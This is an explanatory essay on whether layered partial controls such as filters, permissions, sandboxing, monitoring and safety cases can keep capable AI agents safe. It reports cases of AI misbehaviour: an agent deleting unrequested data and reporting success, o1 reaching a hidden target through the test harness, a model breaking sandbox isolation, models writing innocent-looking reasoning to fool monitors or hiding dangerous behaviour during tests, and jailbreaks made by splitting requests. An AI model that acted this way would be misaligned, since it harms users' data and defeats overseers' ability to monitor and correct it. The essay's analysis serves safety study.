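# Whether partial controls and patches can keep highly capable AI systems safe

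## What partial controls and patches are

Partial controls and patches are safety measures that each deal with part of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system might do. A developer may train a chatbot to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or keep certain passwords away from it. When users find a fault that these measures missed, the developer patches it. No single measure covers everything, and whether a collection of them can keep a system safe is an open question. The question is most pressing for highly capable systems, which match or exceed skilled people at many tasks and can pursue a goal over many steps. These systems have more ways to do something that the designers of their controls didn't anticipate.

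### How developers train and correct a model

The models behind current chatbots are neural networks, large webs of numerical connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine what the model produces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, developers first run an enormous body of text, images and other data through the network. An algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so nobody sets them by hand. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

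Developers instil the habit in post-training. They train the base model further on examples of the behaviour they want, then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or working code. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They keep adjusting the model after release as users report problems.

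This makes correcting a model different from correcting ordinary software, where a programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the lines of code responsible. A model has no such lines, so the developer supplies examples of better behaviour, lets the algorithm adjust the weights, and tests whether the bad behaviour has stopped. It is much harder to tell whether the cause of that behaviour is gone too, because researchers still poorly understand how these models work internally.

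An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. A user states a goal in plain language, and the model proposes a step, such as running a program or opening a web page. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for days. An agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake is text that a person may or may not act on.

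### One agent, three remedies

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a shared project folder and asks it to get a stalled program running again. The disk is full, so the agent deletes two years of measurement data, which nobody asked it to do. The program runs, and the agent reports success. This case is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions an internal agent that, when its commands kept hanging, tried to end every process it had permission to end. The instruction timed out and had no effect.

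The quickest remedy is a rule that blocks the delete command. This is a patch, which corrects one observed or foreseen fault but leaves its cause in place. The agent still treats other people's data as an obstacle, and it can still destroy a file by overwriting it. Real patches often have the same limits. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the race to build superintelligent AI halted, describes one that xAI made to its chatbot Grok. Grok sometimes answered as though it were Elon Musk, the company's head. xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. The instruction addressed the lookups but not the reason a model meant to seek the truth had been consulting its owner's opinions.

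Alternatively, the company can give the agent read-only access to the folder. This is a partial control, a safety measure that constrains only some of a system's possible behaviours, or constrains them only some of the time. Like the patch, it leaves the agent's tendencies unchanged. But the designer needs much less foresight, because they only have to identify the effect to prevent (changed files), not the many ways the agent could cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that restricting an agent's ability to edit files can prevent "unexpected harms from unexpected actions". The control is still partial because the agent can do damage in any other folder where it has write permission, and can send this folder's contents somewhere they should not go. An agent with no write permission anywhere also cannot repair the program, so someone will eventually grant it that permission.

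A nightly backup of the folder does not prevent deletion, but it means the company loses a day's work instead of two years' data. Backups are a further layer, meaning one of several protective measures, meant to hold when others fail. A measure is a layer because of its role, so read-only access is also one once there are backups behind it. Defence in depth is the use of several layers so that safety does not rest on any one of them. It works only to the extent that the layers fail separately, so a backup in the same folder, under the same permissions, adds very little.

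The coverage of a measure is the share of harmful behaviours, foreseen or not, that it prevents. Nobody can calculate this share exactly, because it includes behaviours nobody has foreseen, but comparing two measures is often easy. For example, read-only access stops everything in that folder that blocking the command stops, and much more. Numerical targets define how much coverage is enough, based on the harm and how often people will tolerate it.

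### What each measure covers and leaves open

Developers in 2026 combine safety measures built into the model with others placed around it. The innermost measure is training the model's behaviour. Developers collect requests that the model should decline and train it on suitable refusals. For agents, they can also reward runs in which the model asks before doing something drastic. The effects of this training stay with the model wherever it is used, and they extend to requests that nobody wrote down if those are similar enough to the examples, though no one knows in advance how similar they must be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, concedes in its report on mitigations that safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A few dozen harmful examples in later training can sometimes undo it, and users can get past it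 by rewording a request or splitting it up. Too much safety training makes a model decline ordinary medical questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Much of this work is patching, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

Removing a dangerous ability from a model would be cleaner than training the model not to use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, calls removal ideal but says it has so far been technically elusive.

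A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. Filters work well on content that is plainly harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, but they do badly when a user divides a harmful project into innocent-looking questions or spreads it across several accounts. A filter strict enough to catch nearly everything also blocks a lot of legitimate work. A text filter is close to useless against the file-deleting agent, because the same command can be routine cleanup in one folder and a disaster in another, and you can't tell which from its wording.

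Some limits on access and tools apply to people. The developer can verify users, reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted groups, or release a model in stages. Other limits apply to the model, such as read-only access, caps on how long an agent may run unattended, and a requirement that a person approve certain steps. The Frontier Model Forum values permissions because they limit the harm even if the other safeguards have failed. But permissions don't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. People who approve many requests also tend to trust the system more than they should, and some decisions come too fast for a person to review. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for the boundaries of an agent's authority among developers, the businesses that deploy agents, and users. Even a well-built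 agent can therefore have almost unrestricted access if the office using it sets the agent's permissions carelessly.

Isolation, or sandboxing, goes further and confines the agent to a closed computing environment with little or no connection to outside networks. As long as the isolation holds, it blocks every way the agent could harm the outside world. It does not protect anything inside the environment, including the measurement data if the company put it there, and a developer cannot fully isolate an agent whose job requires acting in the world, such as booking travel or answering customers.

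Unlike all of these, monitoring can catch behaviour nobody listed, if the behaviour is recognisable as bad once seen. Monitoring software can check the agent's actions, the reasoning text it produces on the way to an answer, or the activity inside the network, but each method has gaps. The reasoning text does not always reflect what drives the behaviour, and if developers train a model to satisfy the monitor, the model can learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while the behaviour continues. Checking actions one at a time can miss a series of acceptable steps that add up to an outcome no one would have approved. OpenAI found this with an internal model built for very long tasks, so it added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of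 the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the replay was small and the developer ran it itself.

Shutdown has the widest coverage of any measure because it stops everything a system does, foreseen or unforeseen. But someone has to notice the trouble first, and switching an agent off does not restore files it has already deleted. With an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, the developer cannot shut down copies already in circulation.

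The large developers say openly that none of these measures is enough on its own. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. The first is training the model to behave well. The second is monitoring and access control, designed as if the model were an untrusted employee, which should prevent severe harm if the training has failed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy" and cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as precedents. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically use several mitigations as complementary layers, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found developers adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring.

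These are commitments, mostly from the companies that build the systems, and they show what developers intend more than how well the measures work. The Google DeepMind strategy also depends on a stated assumption that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as the inputs to them grow. If they did, Shah and colleagues think it very likely that there would be some major problem they had failed to foresee. Their layers of protection are meant for the next few steps up in capability, with time to test at each one.

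### Three kinds of unanticipated behaviour

Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that the designers of the controls did not consider when they built them. A trick that every security researcher knows is still unanticipated if the designers had never heard of it. Unanticipated behaviour falls into three kinds, which defeat different measures.

The mildest case is a known fault that reappears on a new kind of input. Developers know that chatbots sometimes help with harmful requests and have trained them to decline, yet researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data. After correction, the file-deleting agent might always ask before deleting a file but still delete a database table without asking, because all the training examples involved files. Patching helps somewhat here, because developers know what the fault looks like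 and can cover more inputs with more varied examples. But even a model trained with a perfect signal can fail in contexts that its training didn't cover.

A new route to a familiar goal is harder to patch. MIRI retells a case from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its model o1. The test asked the model to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug had kept the target computer from starting. The model got the text anyway through the software running the test, a route the testers had not considered. In the shared folder, an agent barred from deleting files might free the same disk space by removing most of the readings from the measurement files. It would obey the rule against deletion, but the data would still be lost. Read-only access would prevent this because it blocks any change to the files, however the agent attempts it.

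An agent can also defeat read-only access by using an ability nobody had tested for. For example, it might exploit a weakness in the permission system to give itself write access. Read-only access would have been a sound control for an agent that could not do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In OpenAI's long-task model, the untested ability was largely persistence. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often kept trying, and in one evaluation the isolation failed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added the monitoring described above before it restored limited use.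 OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

### The question in its two forms

According to MIRI, automated processes grow AI systems that engineers do not understand, so developers can at best patch local problems with little insight into their cause. On this view, there will always be faults that the patches don't cover, and a more capable system will find more of them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a related but stronger argument that complete control of such systems is impossible.

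The opposing view is that every dangerous technology people now live with became safe through a combination of imperfect measures. OpenAI accepts that each safeguard has gaps, but relies on the layers being different enough that a failure rarely gets through all of them. This approach doesn't require a complete list of possible faults, because some safeguards work whatever the cause, just as backups let people recover files no matter what destroyed them.

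The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The argument about finite lists is strong against blocked commands but much weaker against read-only folders and backups, which do not depend on a list. However, those measures do depend on assumptions about what the system can do, and a highly capable system is the most likely to break those assumptions. It is unclear whether such measures can keep working as capabilities grow, or whether they too will eventually cover only what somebody thought of.

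## What it would take for a control to be sufficient

A control is sufficient if it keeps the chance of a stated harm, over a stated period of use, below a stated limit. The same controls can therefore be sufficient in one place and not in another. A read-only folder and a nightly backup may be enough to protect a company's measurement data but far too little to protect a hospital's drug records. A claim of sufficiency that omits the harm, the period or the limit can't be tested. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applies the same principle to all critical software. No system is dependable in every respect and under every condition, so a useful claim must state what it covers.

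AI developers tend not to specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company may release a system with a High level of dangerous capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Neither phrase comes with a probability, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

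### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in older industries have set limits on how likely a catastrophic failure may be. The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart ask that any system failure that would be catastrophic for a large aircraft have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. They derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, so all systems together were allowed to cause one serious accident in ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

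The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt, is a probability of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers have asked for one in 100,000 from new designs. Core damage doesn't in itself harm the public, because the containment building still separates the fuel from people nearby. An aircraft has no comparable protection after a catastrophic failure in flight. The acceptable failure rate for a control therefore depends partly on what other protection remains if it fails.

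In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain events regardless of their estimated likelihood. Aviation rules, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much risk from AI is tolerable.

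### How small risks add up

About 400 power reactors run worldwide. If each only just met the limit of one in 10,000 a year, core damage would occur somewhere about every 25 years. Small chances add up like this wherever there are many uses. If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, one use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

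1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ends in serious harm. The formula gives a 63% chance of at least one such failure each day, and 99.9% over a week. To bring the chance down to 1% a year, the developer would need to lower *p* to about one in 3.6 billion.

If the company with the shared folder runs 5,000 tasks a year with the same agent, it has about a 5% chance of a failure in that year. It may well accept that risk if it has a good backup. The developer, however, must expect roughly one failure a day across all its customers. The two can disagree about whether the agent is safe enough and both be right, because they are considering different periods of use.

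The same formula appears in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli (1993). They point out that it assumes a constant *p*, and that reliability is even harder to establish if *p* drifts over time. This assumption is shaky for AI agents, since developers change *p* every time they update the model. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. This clustering makes a day without failures more likely than the formula suggests, but when failures do occur, many agents fail together.

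### What testing can show

A developer can estimate an agent's failure probability *p* by running it on *n* trial tasks and counting the failures. The agent gets through all *n* without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher *p* would have at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* trials without a failure.

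| Limit on *p*, per task | Clean trials needed | Time to run them at 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about 82 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the developer then patches the agent, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

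This method can't practically verify the aviation limit. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli considered a slightly different case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost rarely allowed more than ten copies.

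Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairs could shorten the wait. If programmers repeatedly test a program and fix the bugs they find, the record of fixes might be used to predict its future failure rate. They took data from an earlier experiment that tracked six programs as bugs were fixed one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. Extending this trend, they found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met its target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about another 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). For the other five programs, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These results suggest that patching is a poor way to reach very low failure rates. The early fixes greatly reduce the failure rate, but the remaining faults cause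 failures so rarely that programmers don't get the chance to fix them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person with no strong prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for some time without failing. That person should give it about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. A year without failure therefore supports only about even odds of another, which is far from showing that the chance of failure is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, justifies somewhat stronger claims, but not claims that strong.

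*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is less pessimistic. It argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Even Butler and Finelli describe a favourable case, in which a system handles one input a month, testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, and testing would take only about 16 days.

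AI agents can log test hours quickly because copies are cheap compared with aircraft computers. A million copies running in parallel would log three billion hours in about four months. But someone also has to judge whether each run went well, and when an agent has spent hours on a task, this may take longer than the run itself. Filters and monitors can do some of the judging, but a failure they miss counts as a clean trial.

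### When trials don't resemble use

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the real tasks, and running more trials doesn't correct for an unfair sample. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of. Clean trials give no information about those tasks, so the agent might fail at all of them. The bound on the overall failure rate then can't fall below one in 1,000, even after a billion clean trials.

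The share of situations a control doesn't cover is probably larger for a highly capable system, and it changes. People give the system jobs its predecessor never had, and its own actions affect the conditions it later faces. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their requests deliberately. A request that would come up by chance once in a billion tasks can come up every day once someone discovers that it works.

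The assumption fails completely if a system behaves differently under test. This is one of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaints about the tests that developers run before release. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that test results mean something only if the model lacks either the ability or the inclination to deceive its testers, and that developers would have to learn this from the tests themselves. He concludes that the procedure is largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. He adds that testers have to use the model before they can know whether it is safe to use, which is itself a risk if the model is good at manipulating people.

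Calling these tests useless goes too far, because a model too weak to recognise a test, or to plan around one, can still be tested in the ordinary way. Records of real use can also reveal a model that behaves well only during tests. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. Still, Häggström is right that a model's ability to spot a test undermines the measurements meant to detect dangerous abilities, and records of real use come too late if the harm is irreversible.

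### Harm that people can and can't undo

When people can reverse a harm, they can also learn from the failure that caused it. If an agent damages a company's files, the company can restore yesterday's copies, losing a day's work, and tighten the agent's permissions. It can decide how many failures to accept by comparing the time saved with the time lost. If an agent saves an hour on most tasks and loses a day on one task in 1,000, few managers would hesitate to use it. Ordinary use then provides the large, realistic sample of the agent's behavior that testers couldn't assemble in advance.

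An irreversible harm allows no second attempt. Nobody can make a public secret private again or revive a dead patient. But irreversible doesn't always mean severe. Losing two years of measurements that had no backup is permanent, but it kills no one. A limit therefore has to reflect both severity and irreversibility. OpenAI's framework does this to some extent. Under it, the company prepares in advance for capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable".

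For an irreversible catastrophe, which can happen only once, the relevant period also lasts as long as people keep running the risk. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to about a 50% chance over 70 years. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. So meeting the same annual limit every year may not be enough. The risk has to keep falling even as the systems become more capable.

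Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out of their difficulty and liked neither. One was to relax the reliability requirement to a level that tests can reach, and the other was to stop relying on experiments to measure reliability. Some partial controls make the relaxed requirement acceptable. With a working backup, a mistaken deletion is a minor loss, so a limit of one in 10,000 might be enough, and 30,000 representative trials can support that. The agent's reliability then matters less, which counts in favour of partial controls, but this helps only with harms that have something like a backup, and human extinction does not.

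### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks a company releasing a powerful AI model has more reason for restraint than the driver, even though the benefit may be much larger, because eight billion lives are at risk, nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of losing them, and the company, unlike the driver, hasn't asked the people it puts at risk.

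He would accept a 10^-30 probability of global catastrophe, since crossing a street may carry a larger one. But a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. He doesn't declare such a risk forbidden based on this calculation, because decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

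The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might avert them. Häggström replies that this figure can't be the accepted risk for each release. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives 35 of them would be below one half. That calculation assumes the risks are independent, which may be too pessimistic, since a string of harmless releases could be evidence that later ones are less dangerous than feared. Still, it shows that a limit on the risk from each model makes no sense without a limit on the total.

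Consent is more complicated than the taxi example suggests. Medical ethics lets each patient refuse, but if every person on Earth could veto an engineering project, no large project would go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters directly consider AI risk. No such election has been held. OpenAI's leaders partly agree with Häggström. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they think society should decide how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses set capability limits. They leave open who would enforce this.

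The weakest part of Häggström's argument is his estimate that the present risk is in double-digit percentages. It's a personal judgement, as he admits, and someone who puts the risk at one in a billion will reach a different verdict. But his demand about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that estimate. If nobody can measure the risk, the people imposing it should have to show beforehand that it is small.

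### Safety cases

Other industries usually show this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument depends on that context, so a safety case for an agent with read-only access no longer holds once someone grants the agent write permission.

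*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how this might work for AI, and it describes four arguments a developer could make. The first is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that controls are strong enough to stop a model that could cause one. The third is that the model is trustworthy enough not to try, even if the controls might fail. Fourth, for systems far more powerful than today's, developers might have to defer to AI advisers they have reason to believe. As models improve, inability becomes harder to argue, and developers have to rely more on controls and trustworthiness. These are much harder to demonstrate, because the evidence has to cover what a capable system would do if it were working against its developer.

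A well-argued safety case can also leave out the accident that actually happens. Touzet and colleagues therefore insist that a safety case can't replace a risk model, which traces each path from hazard to harm step by step and estimates how likely and how severe it is. They add that most published AI risk estimates measure only what models can do, and that these scores should be the starting point for calculating risk.

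The safety argument itself may also be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that engineers should treat their confidence in a safety claim formally, because they can rarely be certain of it. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that a safety case is sound, and the case puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If the case is unsound, it gives them no limit on the risk, and at worst disaster is certain. They can therefore safely claim only that the chance of disaster is no more than about 1%. To support a limit of one in a million, they would have to be 99.9999% sure of the reasoning. The true risk may be far lower, since an unsound argument doesn't make disaster certain, but reviewers would need separate grounds for saying so.

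### What OpenAI asks for, and what would meet the standard

After the summer's agent incidents, OpenAI took up the idea for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." The company conceded that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

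The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as 卜淑情 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On alignment training, the documents should show that the developer has checked the training data and repaired tasks that reward cheating. On containment, they should show that the isolated environments and the infrastructure that hosts them have several layers of security, that testers keep attacking those layers, and that nobody can alter the records of what agents did. The monitoring system should catch known kinds of misbehaviour at a high rate, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

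Much of the rest of the guidelines concerns who checks the argument. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company carries out its plans to pause every affected run. These are sensible defences against wishful thinking, but every reviewer with a veto works for the company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's later use inside and outside the company needs a separate case. OpenAI has since begun to make part of that case. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that a model now needs a safety review before it advances from research to internal use and from there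 to the public.

The evidence needed to show that a control is sufficient depends on the harm. For the agent in the shared folder, the company could make a persuasive case by running 30,000 realistic tasks on copies of its data, confirming that the permissions prevent changes, and restoring a backup every month to prove that it works. If tasks the tests didn't cover go wrong, the company loses a day's work.

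For a harm that would affect everyone, no feasible number of trials would be enough, so the safety case would have to rest mainly on reasons why the harm can't happen. Controls outside the model have an advantage here because engineers can inspect them, for example by checking that a computer network has no connection to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models keep trying to break out. Failed attempts are decent evidence that containment holds against those models, but weaker evidence that it will hold against the next model, which the safety case has to cover. Touzet and colleagues want developers to build AI systems whose properties people can verify, because today's opaque models can't provide the deterministic guarantees that other industries rely on.

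Outsiders are starting to test parts of the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement for six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The claim about detection matters most, because if monitors would miss the reasoning behind an attempt, months of internal use with no recorded attempts may only mean that nobody noticed one.

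## Whether complete control is possible, and what follows if it is not

A safety case aims to show that a risk is small, but Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that even a small risk is too much when a system is smarter than people and could wipe them out. He argues first that nobody can completely control such a system, and then that incomplete control isn't enough. Most of the paper defends the first claim. Only a few sentences defend the second, although the case against partial controls and patches depends on it.

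### An unlimited supply of failures

A program that plays noughts and crosses has so few possible moves that a programmer can check them all and correct every mistake. Yampolskiy thinks any narrow system can be made safe this way, at least in theory. A general system can make infinitely many decisions, so it can fail in infinitely many ways. However many failures its developer patches, infinitely many remain. He describes AI safety research so far as "a fixed set of rules for an infinite set of problems". Each patch may also introduce new weaknesses.

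Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that the developer can't prevent the problem by predicting what the system will do. Suppose someone could accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any human. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction.

This proof leaves some kinds of prediction possible. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would make, but they correctly expected it to try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes without knowing the steps, and that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. People can also predict some things a system won't do. For example, a chess program won't move a rook diagonally, because the software running the game rejects illegal moves. Read-only access blocks edits in the same way, as long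 as the permission system has no flaw. However, people only partly know the rules of the world outside a chessboard. Yampolskiy cites human psychology as an area where a clever system could find strategies nobody had imagined. The agent in the shared folder might gain write access without breaking the permission system, by sending a tired administrator a convincing request.

### Kinds of control

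Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the exercise would do them good.

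He argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. Explicit control fails because no system can obey the order "Disobey!", and delegated control leaves the decisions to the machine. The other two trade some safety for some control. The paradoxical order is a weak argument, since no human employee could obey it either. The company with the shared folder loses nothing if its agent replies that the order makes no sense. The trade-off is more serious, because an agent that always follows orders will follow harmful ones, and letting it overrule those orders gives it the final say.

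Yampolskiy allows for a compromise in which people give up some of a system's capability to keep some control. He thinks such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. But he also says that partial control, meaning any incomplete control over a system, even through many safety measures combined, is probably "insufficient in most cases". His main reason is the size of the possible harm. He writes that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

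The paper considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. Such a system would be far more powerful than the file-deleting agent. Yampolskiy expects developers to face the worst case eventually, and he hasn't softened his view since. The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, a September 2026 podcast interview, presents safe general superintelligence as mathematically impossible. Several formal results seem to support that claim.

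### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a computer program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used this result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) to argue that nobody can build a perfect harm detector.

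The proof supposes that a detector can examine any program and its input and correctly determine whether running it will harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes, so the detector's output for it would show whether *T* finishes. No procedure can determine this for every *T*, so the detector can't exist.

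Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and that at least one harmful action is available to it. They also work with Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state a real computer can reach, but in practice there are far too many.

Their definition of containment matters more, because it requires a control to stop the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and to allow it to act otherwise. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not a control that stops everything harmful along with some things that are harmless. Suppose the agent in the shared folder runs a long calculation and will delete the data if the calculation ever finishes. No general method can predict whether the deletion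 will happen, but read-only access prevents it. The company could also stop every calculation after an hour. It can find out whether a calculation finishes within an hour by running a copy in isolation for that long. These controls don't need a perfect detector, but they sometimes block useful work.

People can also settle the question for particular programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any procedure for the halting problem goes wrong on infinitely many cases but may still be right about others. Individual cases can be hard, as Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate with the "busy beaver", the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all machines of the same size. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified the busy beavers with up to four working states but not the one with five.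 Modern AI systems are much more complex than these machines, so cases involving them may be even harder, but the example also shows that people can solve individual cases without a general method.

Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program has some desired property. They have used it for safety-critical tasks such as scheduling trains, where they can restrict the program and its inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it. They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people use their phones without worry. They doubt that similar confidence in a superintelligence would be justified, but concede that computability theory can't settle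 the question.

### Systems designed to be checkable

Yampolskiy considers the obvious objection to these theorems, that developers don't have to control an arbitrary program and can instead design one whose safety they can check. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, but that this is fortunately not the task.

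Yampolskiy agrees in theory but expects developers to build something close to an arbitrary program anyway. He puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%, because a large machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, of whom up to 100 attend its safety workshop. The chance rises to about 9% if those researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues. Conference attendance is a poor basis for this estimate, since a few large developers build the most capable models and all of them employ safety researchers.

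A better reason to doubt that Russell's answer applies to current models is that he excludes methods that guarantee people won't understand the result. Current training comes close to being such a method, because it produces weights that researchers mostly can't read. So far, developers can make only the controls around a model checkable.

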